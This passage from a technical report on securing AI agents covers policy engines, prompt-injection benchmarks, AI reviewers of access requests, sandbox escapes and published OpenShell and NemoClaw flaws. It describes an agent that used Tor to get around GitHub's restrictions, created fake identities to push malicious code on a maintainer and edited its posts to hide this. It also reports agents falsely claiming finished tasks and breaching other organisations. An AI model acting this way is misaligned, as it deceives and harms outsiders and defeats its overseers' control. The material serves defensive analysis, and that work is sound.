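*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) solves this by first running the command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls and holds any outgoing web request at a proxy. It then translates the calls into simple actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks these against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the request. Otherwise it discards both.

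Tether also keeps a security label on every file. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, then tries the same upload again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. Sistla and colleagues point out that OpenShell's rules keep no such labels and that its prover checks actions individually.

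The engine is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, and seven properties of the policy used with it have been proved. One is that confidential data can reach only local machines and approved services, and another is that the agent can never gain administrator rights after it has read untrusted material. These properties hold over a sequence of any number of requests, so they are much stronger than a containment proof about one request. An AI model helped to write the proofs, but that doesn't weaken them, since Lean checks each step.

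### The effect on attacks and on useful work

Three of the teams used AgentDojo, a set of 97 office tasks and 949 attacks in areas such as banking and travel. Tether's tests used recorded sessions of coding agents.

| System | Test | Attacks | Useful work | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Success fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | Under 1 ms for a typical check |
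| AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao) | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | Success fell from 33.2% to 0% | Tasks completed fell by 7.2 points | Under 0.2 ms per check |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | Nearly all stopped | 77% of tasks completed, against 84% without it | Nearly three times as many tokens |
| Tether (Sistla and colleagues) | Two sets of coding sessions | All 344 within its scope blocked | 4.7% of harmless sessions blocked | Tracing slowed the experiments significantly |

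The table can't be used to rank the systems. With GPT-4o and no added defence, 25.2% of attacks succeeded in FORGE's tests but 45.6% in AgentCap's, so the conditions clearly differed. AgentCap's figures also come from single runs, and with GPT-4o it still let 5.1% of attacks through. Across these tests, though, rules outside the model stopped most attacks, and checking them took almost no time. The larger delay came from the agent trying to find another way after a refusal. FORGE raised the average AgentDojo run from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds.

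The main drawback is lost work, and how much is lost depends heavily on the policy. FORGE's tests included a much simpler defence, in which a model picked the tools each task would need and blocked the rest. It let 3.1% of attacks succeed, but agents using it completed 73.4% of tasks. A company that would lose little from a successful attack might reasonably prefer it to FORGE. Enforcement can also improve results where the rules describe the job well. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, because it refused actions that broke the airline's rules and explained why, and the agents then corrected themselves.

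Tether's perfect score covers only sessions in which Tether could trace every action, so it leaves out database queries and programs that keep running in the background. The team also refined the policy by running it on the benchmark's own sessions, which probably makes both figures look better than they should. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, by contrast, froze their policies before testing. Tether still did better than Claude Code's auto mode, which many developers now use and in which an AI model reviews each command. Auto mode caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy in writing, it blocked fewer harmless sessions but also missed more attacks.

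### What no such proof covers

A containment proof shows only that a policy stays within a specified boundary. If the boundary allows every request to the payment service, the solver will correctly prove that a policy allowing the fraudster's payment is contained. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that AWS accepts this limit, saying a Greenlight proof applies only to the policies and system that the customer has specified and modelled. Similar errors appeared in research on AgentCap, where most kinds of attack that still succeeded against it with GPT-4o used a value that the policy had failed to protect or a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

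A service may also behave differently from the prover's model of it. For example, some web services accept a header that makes them handle a POST request as a deletion. If the policy allows POST requests so that the agent can add notes to a supplier's page, and the prover has no variable for headers, the proof will be valid even though the agent can delete the page.

The code that enforces the rules can also have bugs. If a proxy parses a path incorrectly, it can let through a request that a rule verified by the solver should block. In Tether, for example, the proofs concern simple actions such as "copy", and a separate program translates system calls into those actions. When an AI agent tried to defeat an early version, 40% of its attacks succeeded, partly because the translator missed hard links, which give one file a second name. The team fixed the gaps over three versions, and the rate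 fell to zero. That result is encouraging, but it comes from testing, and nobody has proved that the translator is complete.

Some harmful actions comply with the rules. A supplier on the approved list can inflate a bill, and a coding agent can write a security hole into a file it is supposed to edit. Sistla and colleagues call these semantic attacks and say that no formal monitor can stop them without also blocking useful work. An agent's written answers can also cause harm. Some of the attacks that got past FORGE and AgentCap aimed only to change the agent's answer, which neither system checks. If the accounts-payable agent falsely reports that it has verified Hartley's new bank details by phone, there is no action for an engine to block, but a clerk who believes the report may add the fraudster's account to the list.

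### Who writes the rules

Someone has to decide what the agent may do, and this is slow work. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. Their own policy has 24 rules and long lists of exceptions.

Vendors therefore use AI models to write the first draft. Greenlight's model works from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. The service shows which of the recorded calls the draft would block, and staff approve or reject it. Relying on past logs is risky, because if the agent has been sending unnecessary data to some host for months, a policy based on those logs may allow it permanently. FORGE can also translate written instructions into Datalog with a model's help, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation has no formal guarantee. They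 recommend checking that every written requirement has a rule and that every rule has a requirement. For the finance office, an accountant would need to take part, because a security engineer may not know that Hartley adds a delivery charge in winter.

Another approach, used by Progent, is to have a model write a new policy for each task. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's comparison, Progent completed 68% of AgentDojo's tasks when there were no attacks, while AgentCap completed 78% with policies written in advance. Progent's policies often limited a value to what the model had expected from the request, and so blocked legitimate calls. An invoice agent would often have this problem, because it can't know which suppliers have sent invoices until it reads the day's mail.

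### Why people approve without reading

When an agent needs something its policy doesn't allow, most products ask a person. NVIDIA's Red Team warns that users get into the habit of approving risky actions without reviewing them. Anthropic found that its users approved 93% of requests, which fits this warning, although many of those requests were no doubt harmless.

The habit of approving everything is a sensible response to what reviewers see. Suppose one session in a thousand contains an attack, and a monitor as good as Tether catches every attack but also stops 4.7% of harmless sessions. Out of 1,000 sessions, the reviewer sees one real attack and about 47 false alarms. Approving them all is right 98% of the time and takes a second each. A refusal stops the agent's work, and someone will ask why. The requests are also often hard to understand, since changing a few lines in a policy file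 can have consequences that only a specialist would notice.

The Red Team recommends asking users for approval less often. A company would block access to its most sensitive files with no option for users to approve it, allow routine work without asking, and leave only unforeseen cases to a person. For those cases, the Red Team wants a new approval each time, because a single approval that covers many later uses is not an adequate control. OpenShell normally keeps an approved address in the sandbox's policy, so later uses don't need a new approval. Asking every time produces more requests and therefore more careless approvals, while asking once lets permissions accumulate. Neither approach is clearly better, though asking every time seems worth the annoyance for a service that can move money.

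A prover can at least help a reviewer understand each request. In OpenShell's design for agent-proposed policy changes, the agent explains what it wants, and the prover separately works out what authority the change would add. In one sample finding, the program curl would gain the ability to send PUT requests to GitHub. The reviewer then doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation, which a planted instruction may have shaped.

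Automated review takes most requests away from people, who would instead decide carefully on the agent's boundary once rather than rush through hundreds of single requests. An AI model judges whether a proposed change makes sense for the task, and a fixed check confirms that the result stays inside the boundary. The model can be fooled, but its mistakes can't take the agent past the boundary if the boundary and the check are sound. In an NVIDIA test that Biometric Update describes, OpenShell rejected the one proposal that an AI reviewer had wrongly approved.

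An agent that can obtain anything inside the boundary without asking a person may, over several months, obtain all of it. OpenShell's developers have tested a further check that would limit how much a single change can add, but an agent could still make many small changes. The finance department should therefore choose a boundary it would be willing to grant in full on the first day. If it would never let the agent edit bank details, the boundary must exclude that from the start, because the agent may later gain that access without anyone being asked.

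## What controlled tests have shown

NVIDIA tested whether a persistent agent can get an AI reviewer to grant it more access, and published the results on 27 August 2026 in a research note titled *Adversarial prototype*. The results matter to any company that wants software, rather than a person, to approve its agents' requests.

### An AI reviewer under pressure

Challenger agents tried to obtain write access to a protected GitHub repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions, according to Biometric Update, and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it became active, and no challenger wrote to the repository.

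In the May version of NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, an operator had to enable the feature, and a developer had to approve or reject each rule that an agent proposed. In the August prototype, an AI model approved or rejected the rules.

The challengers were more hostile than an ordinary agent would be. Blanco (2026), in *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA*, reports that they ran with reduced safeguards and spent up to two hours trying to persuade the reviewer.

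A buyer needs to know which check rejected the bad policy, but Biometric Update does not identify it. OpenShell may have rejected the policy because its text did not follow the required format, in which case a correctly written request for the same access would have passed. Or the policy prover may have found that the rule went beyond a fixed boundary, and would also have rejected a correctly formatted version. The word "malformed" suggests the format check but does not prove it.

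NVIDIA's spring design gives another reason for doubt. The prover could clear proposals that added no significant authority, but a person or an AI reviewer decided on those it found did. The same reviewer that made the mistake would therefore have made the final decision on a well-formed request for write access. NVIDIA still describes the prover's findings as evidence for human and AI reviewers. A boundary that overrides the reviewer would solve this, but OpenShell's developers had not finished that feature in June. Unless the August prototype already enforced such a boundary, a well-formed version of the proposal would probably have taken effect.

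A buyer could test OpenShell's fixed check in an afternoon by replacing the AI reviewer with a script that approves everything and then submitting a well-formed request for write access to a protected repository. If OpenShell loads the new policy, the AI reviewer is the only real safeguard against such requests. The same script could submit hundreds of variants, which would test the fixed check far more thoroughly than waiting for a good reviewer to approve a bad request by mistake.

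NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recommends letting signals such as anomaly scores tighten an agent's access but never widen it. A reviewing model's verdict differs a little from an anomaly score, but it is also a fallible estimate, and in the August prototype it widened access. The prototype is compatible with NVIDIA's rule only if a fixed boundary limits what the reviewing model can grant.

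### What twelve clean sessions can support

Suppose that every session has the same chance *p* of a breach and that the sessions don't affect one another. The chance of twelve clean sessions in a row is then (1 − *p*) to the twelfth power. To find the highest breach rate that is still compatible with NVIDIA's result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

```
(1 − p)^12 = 0.05
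p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22
```

If the true breach rate were 22% a session, a tester would still see twelve clean sessions about one time in twenty. At that rate, a company that ran one such session every working day would have a breach about once a week. The true rate may well be far lower, but twelve sessions are too few to tell. Lower limits need many more sessions:

| Clean sessions in a row | Highest breach rate still compatible |
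|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The sessions were not really comparable either, since two lasted four times as long as the others. Counting hours instead of sessions avoids this problem. The challengers had nine hours in total. If the risk is constant over time, nine hours without a breach are compatible with a breach as often as every three hours, which is weak assurance for agents that companies expect to run for days.

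Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but an attacker can learn from each failure. Under the procedure NVIDIA documented in May, an agent whose proposed rule is rejected receives the reason and can submit a revised one. An honest agent needs that feedback to ask for something narrower, but a hijacked agent can use it to learn what the reviewer objects to. Because OpenShell is open source, an outside attacker can also practice on a private copy for months, then attack the company once with the version that worked. The company's risk then depends on whether a working attack exists and whether anyone has found it. A month's work by skilled people with a reward for success would reveal more about that than another thousand half-hour sessions with the same challengers.

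The reviewer made one mistake in 416 decisions, or 0.24%, but this figure may understate how often it approves proposals it should refuse. It could make this kind of mistake only on proposals that should have been refused, and if there were only 40 of those, it missed one in 40. In the published results, the check behind the reviewer faced only one wrongly approved proposal, which it stopped. A check that caught only one such proposal in twenty would have a 5% chance of producing the same result.

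### How often the model's own defences fail

OpenAI has wider experience with a similar reviewer, Auto-review, in its Codex coding agent. Most of the agent's actions run in the sandbox without approval, and Auto-review judges the few that need it. It approves about 99% of those, and sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval.

The share of dangerous actions that the reviewer catches is more informative. In OpenAI's evaluations it caught 99.3% and 96.1%, though the company warns that these figures are no guarantee. At 96.1%, about one dangerous action in 26 gets through. If the reviewer's errors were independent, an agent that tried 20 different dangerous actions would have a 55% chance of getting at least one approved. Auto-review therefore suits a developer guarding against an agent's occasional mistakes better than a finance department expecting deliberate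 attacks.

Repeated attempts also make prompt injection more likely to succeed. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, the success rate rises from about 0.1% on one attempt to 5 or 6% after a hundred. Repetition alone could explain this rise, since a hundred independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would succeed at least once 9.5% of the time. The reported rate is probably lower because some tasks resisted every attempt. On these figures, an attacker mostly needs to keep trying, and can also spread the attempts across many victims. A fraudster who sent one email to each of 5,000 companies with such agents could expect about five of the agents to follow its instructions.

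In the AgentCap experiments, attacks on an undefended GPT-5.4 had a 33.2% success rate. That is more than 300 times Anthropic's single-attempt figure, but the two teams used different attacks and tasks.

Developers publish injection rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. To interpret a rate, a buyer also needs to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, what kind of work the agent was doing and whether the developer had switched on extra filters. For the accounts-payable agent, the most relevant figure would come from attacks hidden in emails and documents, with at least a hundred attempts each, against the exact model version the company uses.

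An agent that rarely falls for blatant attacks may still be vulnerable to subtle ones. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes RedCode, a benchmark of more than 4,000 risky coding tasks that its makers ran on 19 models. The models refused dangerous operating-system actions more often than they refused code with subtle bugs. An invoice with one changed account number is more like a subtle bug than a dangerous operating-system action.

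### Harmful actions without an attacker

Even a model that resisted every injection could act against its operator's wishes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this during a routine exercise in July 2026. Its staff ran a cyber-security challenge for agents on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

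AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created several fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm, though it says some attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

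The agents ran in virtual machines, and none of them tried to break out. They didn't need to, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. A default-deny network policy would have blocked the connection to Tor, the anonymity network that one agent used to get around GitHub's restrictions. Many coding agents need access to GitHub itself, but a rule that allowed reading and refused writing would have kept the malicious code change inside the sandbox. These conclusions are inferred from how the controls are designed, since nobody has rerun the incident with OpenShell in place.

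AISI's figures come to 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took no such action in their 44 combined runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of this activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge, although agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. A finance department therefore can't apply the 8% figure to its own agent. But a single well-documented case is enough to show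 that a capable agent may deceive strangers to finish a task even when nobody has told it to.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but the alert came only on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected Tor traffic. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. It isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. If it had used an emergency stop of the kind vendors advertise and cut the agents off in 35 seconds, it would have saved less than an hour out of about three days.

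AISI is now adding live monitoring to these exercises, along with the detailed network controls it already used in its other evaluations. Its new approach resembles the profile NVIDIA recommends for red-team agents and models without guardrails, in which the runtime blocks communications by default and quarantines agents automatically.

### Harm through email and chat

Unlike AISI's exercise, in which agents sought people out, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents that people contact, as suppliers do in accounts payable. These agents ran in isolated virtual machines and had their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, lasting memory, files and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some as ordinary users and some as attackers. The paper describes eleven cases in detail.

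Several of the harms came through channels that the agents had permission to use. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. The virtual machine did not prevent either of the following failures. In one, an agent declined to give out a social security number when asked for it directly, but then forwarded the whole email containing it. In the other, a researcher copied the owner's display name on Discord, opened a new private channel and got the agent to follow instructions there.

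Other agents ran destructive commands or used up computing resources without limit, and attackers gained partial control of some systems. Isolation helps by confining the damage to one machine, but that machine held the agent's memory and email set-up, which were most of what the owner had to lose. A company would benefit more from isolation if it kept its records elsewhere and made regular backups.

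Runtime controls would have handled some of these failures better than others. The impersonation worked because the agent relied on a display name, and a harness that checked the account behind each message could have prevented it. To stop the forwarded email, a policy engine would have needed to identify the private data in it and determine that the recipient had no right to that data, which requires the kind of tracking FORGE provides. Neither control would help with another problem in the study, where agents reported that they had completed a task but the state of the system contradicted them.

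*Agents of Chaos* was an exploratory study, so it does not measure how often any of these failures occur. The researchers selected representative cases and also reported some unsuccessful attempts. Buyers can best use the study as a list of things to try on their own agents. Most of these tests need only an email account and some persistence.

### Known weaknesses and chosen settings

In SandboxEscapeBench, the container test mentioned earlier, capable models were able to find and exploit known weaknesses in container sandboxes. Its paper, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), advises developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

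Newer models will probably escape more often from the same containers, so the published rates are best treated as a minimum. Each scenario contains a known misconfiguration or a flaw that the testers introduced. The benchmark can therefore show whether an agent would exploit an operator's mistake, which is a common danger, but not whether it could find a new flaw in a patched, well-configured sandbox. AI models have become much better at finding software flaws, so a good score on this benchmark gives little assurance that such a sandbox would hold.

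If a model escapes from a container in a test, the result stays relevant until someone fixes the weakness, because stronger models can probably escape too. If a model fails to escape, it would be a mistake to assume that later models will also fail. AISI admits to a similar mistake with open internet access, which it had judged an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Prompt-injection rates are harder to project. A newer model may recognise more planted instructions, but it can also do more damage when it follows one.

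Every result also depends on the configuration tested. NVIDIA's challengers failed to write to the repository under the settings NVIDIA chose, but the same write could succeed at a company that left OpenShell's request-level rules in their default logging mode. AISI's configuration was unusually permissive, which probably produced more misbehaviour than a company would see. A buyer can correct for these differences only by repeating the important tests with its own settings.

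The credibility of a result also depends on what the tester had to gain. NVIDIA designed and ran the August test and promotes the product, so its report that no challenger succeeded deserves some caution. Its admission that the reviewer made a mistake is easier to believe, because NVIDIA had no commercial reason to invent one. AISI's account of its own exercise is also easier to believe, because it is embarrassing to AISI, which plans to have METR, an independent evaluator, review it. Academic teams have an interest in finding failures, because a paper reporting that agents behaved well for two weeks would have attracted few readers.

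NVIDIA acknowledges that infrastructure enforcement "is not infallible" and that policies can be wrong. It also asks vendors to state the exact paths a security claim covers, its assumptions and what it leaves out. By that standard, the August result supports only the claim that, over nine hours, agents with reduced safeguards did not gain write access to one GitHub repository protected by an AI reviewer and OpenShell's policy checks. The test did not cover data theft or the misuse of access an agent already has, and a company that changes the reviewing model would need to run it again.

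## Flaws and incidents in systems in use

On 25 August 2026, two days before it published the results of its adversarial test, NVIDIA disclosed 18 vulnerabilities in NemoClaw and OpenShell. Six were in OpenShell, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). NVIDIA rated two of the OpenShell flaws 9.9 out of 10 for severity, and another let requests bypass a network rule.

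### Six flaws in OpenShell

The ratings follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which measures how easy an attack is and how much damage it could do, but not how likely anyone is to try it. The first flaw rated 9.9 let an attacker escape from the sandbox. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), the Croatian national response team's copy of the public record, the attack works over a network, needs no unusual conditions or help from a user, and can affect systems beyond OpenShell. The score is just short of 10 because the attacker needs some basic access first. That requirement offers little protection against a sandbox escape, since a hijacked agent can already run code inside the sandbox.

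NVIDIA published the kind of each flaw. The assumptions in the last column follow from the kind.

| Part of OpenShell | Kind of flaw | Rating | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Uncontrolled search path | 9.9 | A file found by name is the genuine one |
| Sandbox creation | Incomplete list of forbidden inputs | 9.9 | The developers had thought of every dangerous input |
| Network rules | Path traversal | 8.5 | The proxy and the service interpret a path in the same way |
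| Handling of the gateway | Command injection | High | The gateway is honest |
| Running commands in a sandbox | Command injection | Medium | Text supplied as data stays data |
| Proxy for model calls | Improper encoding of output | 5.2 | Text passed along can't change the meaning of a message |

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) attributes the escape to the search path. A program with this weakness looks for a helper program or library in several folders, and an attacker can influence at least one of them. The program may then load the attacker's file and run it with the program's own privileges, which makes the program a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The attacker doesn't need a bug in the Linux kernel, because the flaw is in the software meant to add protection on top of it.

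The second 9.9 flaw was in the interface for creating sandboxes. According to CERT.hr, its list of disallowed inputs was incomplete. Such a list blocks only the inputs its developers anticipated. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to decide what to permit and refuse everything else. OpenShell's network rules do this, but this part of the sandbox-creation code evidently did not. An agent should have no access to this interface, so the more likely attacker is a dishonest employee or someone with an employee's login.

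The path traversal flaw matters most to companies that rely on detailed network rules. The attacker writes a path that seems to lie inside a permitted folder, such as /suppliers/, but leads somewhere else once the service interprets it. The proxy approves what looks like a request for supplier data, and the service might return payroll data. A policy prover can't catch this kind of parsing mistake. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) rates the risk to confidentiality as high and the risk of tampering as low.

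NIST's *CVE-2026-65091 Detail* (2026) describes the gateway flaw, which affected every platform and could let a malicious gateway make OpenShell run operating-system commands. Whoever controls a gateway can already loosen the rules for many sandboxes, and this flaw would have let them run code as well. The remaining two flaws were harder to exploit or did less damage. stack.watch's *OS Command Injection in NVIDIA OpenShell Exec Handler* (2026) classes the first as a complex attack, and CERT.hr says only attackers with local access could exploit the second, which is in the proxy for model calls.

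### Old versions

The sandbox escape affected every version of OpenShell up to 0.0.33. That includes the version NVIDIA launched in March, when it claimed that even a compromised agent could not override its constraints.

NVIDIA had apparently fixed the escape long before it told anyone. According to NVIDIA, version 0.0.112 of NemoClaw included OpenShell 0.0.106, and that release seems to date from around the time of the bulletin. Lutra Security's copy of the record shows that NVIDIA reserved an identifier for the flaw on 21 July, five weeks before publication. Companies that updated regularly had therefore probably been safe for some time before they learned of the risk, but those that had frozen an early version to keep their agents stable had no warning until August. Attackers could have learned of the flaw earlier, because OpenShell is open source and anyone can compare two versions of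 the code to see what the developer fixed.

Delaying the announcement is normal practice and gives users time to update before the details are public. It works badly for a buyer whose supplier builds OpenShell into another product and updates it twice a year. Such a buyer can't rely on bulletins alone and needs to know which version of OpenShell the product contains. Public warnings didn't always specify the affected versions. The Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), which the Canadian government issued the next day, listed the affected releases of NemoClaw and OpenShell only as "multiple versions".

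Installing an update may not be enough either. According to NVIDIA's release notes for NemoClaw, existing sandboxes keep their old images, the packaged software they started from, until someone rebuilds them. An administrator could update NemoClaw and still have an agent running on unpatched libraries months later. Long-running agents are the most likely to be affected, and they have also had the most time to collect permissions.

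NVIDIA still describes NemoClaw as an early preview. Less than nine months after its launch, it had reached version 0.0.140, which works out to a new version about every two days. A finance department can't review software at that pace, so it would have to run either code that nobody in the company has examined or code with known flaws. Most companies are better off updating promptly and running a short set of automated tests on each new version.

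### Secrets carried into the sandbox

NVIDIA disclosed a NemoClaw flaw in April, with a severity rating of 8.6. When NemoClaw created a sandbox, it let in some of the host's environment variables, the named values that a computer passes to its programs. Planted text could then make the agent read these variables and send them to an attacker, according to *CVE-2026-24222* (2026), a page from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Version 0.0.18 fixed the flaw.

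This flaw matters to anyone who relies on placeholders, because operators often keep access keys in environment variables. Even if OpenShell replaced every key the operator had registered, a real key could remain in the sandbox because NemoClaw had copied it from the host with the other environment variables. The mistake was to assume that a new sandbox contains no secrets. An operator can check for this by listing the variables in a new sandbox and looking for working keys.

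The UAE Cyber Security Council described a second flaw from the same bulletin, which NVIDIA fixed in version 0.0.13. NemoClaw failed to refuse a configured address from a special range, which could expose information. This looks like the same mistake as in the sandbox-creation code, where the list of what to forbid was incomplete.

### The model server next to the sandbox

NemoClaw can set up Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, for companies that want to use their own hardware. In *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (2026), Ofek Itach and Elad Luz of Oasis Security report that this set-up could let a website take control of the model server when someone on that computer visited a malicious page. They attribute the weakness to a combination of choices that each had a reason.

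The model server Ollama does not require a password. It normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and it checks the host name in each request to keep websites from reaching it through a visitor's browser. An agent in a Docker container can't use a server that accepts only local connections, so NemoClaw opened Ollama to every network the computer was on, which also disabled the host-name check. Other devices on the office network could then contact Ollama directly, and websites could reach it through DNS rebinding, an old technique for making a browser treat a local service as part of an outside site.

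Ollama's developers added the host-name check after researchers reported the same kind of attack in 2024, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). NemoClaw's configuration switched the check off. Its installer also displayed a message that Ollama was running on "localhost", which most users would take to mean that only their own computer could reach it.

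An attacker with this access could delete models or use the company's GPU. More seriously, the attacker could make a lasting change to the model's template, which turns the harness's list of messages into the text that the model processes. Itach and Luz showed that such a change could add a hidden instruction to every later conversation. The instruction still applied when the agent supplied its own system prompt, and the model's name and size stayed the same. In their demonstration, an agent answered a simple question normally before someone opened the malicious page. Afterwards, its answer to the same question included a marker that the researchers had planted.

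For the accounts-payable agent, the hidden instruction might be to treat a particular bank account as already verified. A filter that scans supplier emails would miss the instruction because it doesn't arrive by email. CaMeL would lose much of its protection because it depends on keeping an attacker's text away from its planning model. The payment service's list of approved accounts would still block a payment to that account.

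Itach and Luz argue that the damage from a hijacked agent depends on what the agent is authorised to use, not on its sandbox. Oasis has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells security for the identities of software and agents. Cyera, another security company, agreed in July to buy Oasis for a reported $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026). The argument still holds for this flaw, since the attacker could influence what the agent did with its tools without breaking out of the sandbox.

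The finding also shows a limit to the privacy that local models offer. Destination routing to a local server keeps prompts from an outside provider, but it doesn't control who else can contact that server. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-testing company Black Duck made a similar distinction to SiliconANGLE, saying that "local" describes where the model runs and "private" describes who can reach it.

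### Which installations were fixed

Published accounts of the repair disagree, mostly about version numbers. The evidence supports these conclusions:

| System | When it was exposed | When it was safe from this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Up to version 0.0.25, or somewhat later | Version 0.0.35 at the latest |
| macOS | Before version 0.0.35 | Version 0.0.35 at the latest |
| Windows, with Ollama running on the Windows side | Still exposed on 25 August | By the current documentation; exact version unclear |

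Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux. NVIDIA's bulletin names only Linux. It lists versions up to 0.0.25 as affected but also gives 0.0.25 as the version that contains the fix, as eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) points out. An administrator running 0.0.25 would have to check whether it contains the fix.

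NVIDIA's documentation helps reconcile the two accounts. Its *Use a Local Inference Server* for version 0.0.31 already describes a proxy in front of Ollama that requires a secret token. The main fix on Linux and macOS therefore came before the version Luz named, although 0.0.35 may have closed some remaining gap. According to both accounts, versions 0.0.35 and later are safe.

NVIDIA took longer to fix the problem on Windows. In the edition for version 0.0.35, NemoClaw still opened the Windows server to every network, without the proxy. Luz said that Windows users had only a warning. The Hacker News examined NVIDIA's documentation and source code on the day of the disclosure and found the Windows server still open, although anyone could by then read how the attack worked. According to NVIDIA's *Set Up Ollama*, the current software restricts the Windows server to local connections, and NemoClaw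 refuses to use a server that accepts a request with an untrusted host name. The change may have come with version 0.0.121, when NVIDIA reworked the Windows set-up. The Windows server still has no password, so its protection depends on nobody removing the restriction to local connections.

NVIDIA and Oasis also described the danger differently. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.1, assumed an attacker on a neighbouring network, and warned that the flaw could disclose information or interrupt service. Oasis attacked from a web page, altered the model, and tested the whole attack on macOS, which NVIDIA does not list as affected. A security team that read only NVIDIA's entry might have decided that a Mac on a trusted office network needed no attention.

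Nobody had reported a real attack by 25 August. That is weak evidence of safety, because a poisoned model looks unchanged and its owner has little reason to investigate. A company that ran an exposed version can remove any altered template by deleting its local models and downloading them again. It would also want to review what its agent did before then.

### Programs around the sandbox

Several of NemoClaw's other flaws were in the tools that make an agent convenient to use. An attacker with local access could inject operating-system commands through the bridge that connects the agent to Telegram, a chat service, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw OS Cmd Injection via Telegram Bridge (CVE-2026-65096)* (2026). A helper for remote access had weak authentication, which stack.watch says an attacker could exploit over a network without an account, though not easily. The installation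 process could run untrusted code, according to stack.watch, and NVIDIA acknowledged that NemoClaw did not protect some credentials well enough.

In each case the developers trusted something they should have checked, such as the text of a message, the identity of a caller or the source of a downloaded program. These tools run outside the agent's sandbox or prepare it, so a strong sandbox does not make up for mistakes in them. NemoClaw had twice as many flaws in the August bulletin as OpenShell. A buyer who studies only the isolation layer would miss most of the flaws listed.

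In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security described seven cases which show that software outside the sandbox is part of the security boundary if it trusts the agent's output. One example of such software is the code formatter in OpenAI's account of Codex. Another is a finance clerk's spreadsheet program, if it runs any macros or formulas in the agent's payment report when the clerk opens it.

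NVIDIA has repaired weaknesses of this sort in NemoClaw. Users can copy files out of a sandbox with a download command, and the agent decides what those files are. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the command has rejected any folder containing a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) since version 0.0.121. A copying tool that followed such a link could handle a different file from the one the user wanted. Version 0.0.134 added a similar check for links in the destination on the host. The notes list both changes among dozens of ordinary improvements, so a count of published vulnerabilities would not include them.

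### Agents that broke into other organisations

The flaws described so far let an attacker use the agent or its software against the company that runs it. In two of the year's most prominent incidents, agents intruded on somebody else.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials, among other means, to reach its production systems, Digital Trends reported. A service they were allowed to use failed to contain them. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

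Companies usually buy an agent runtime to protect themselves, but the victims here did not control the runtime and could rely only on their own defences. Credential injection would not necessarily have helped, because it does not stop the agent from using keys it finds elsewhere. Strict egress rules do more to protect outsiders, as long as no allowed service lets the agent bypass them.

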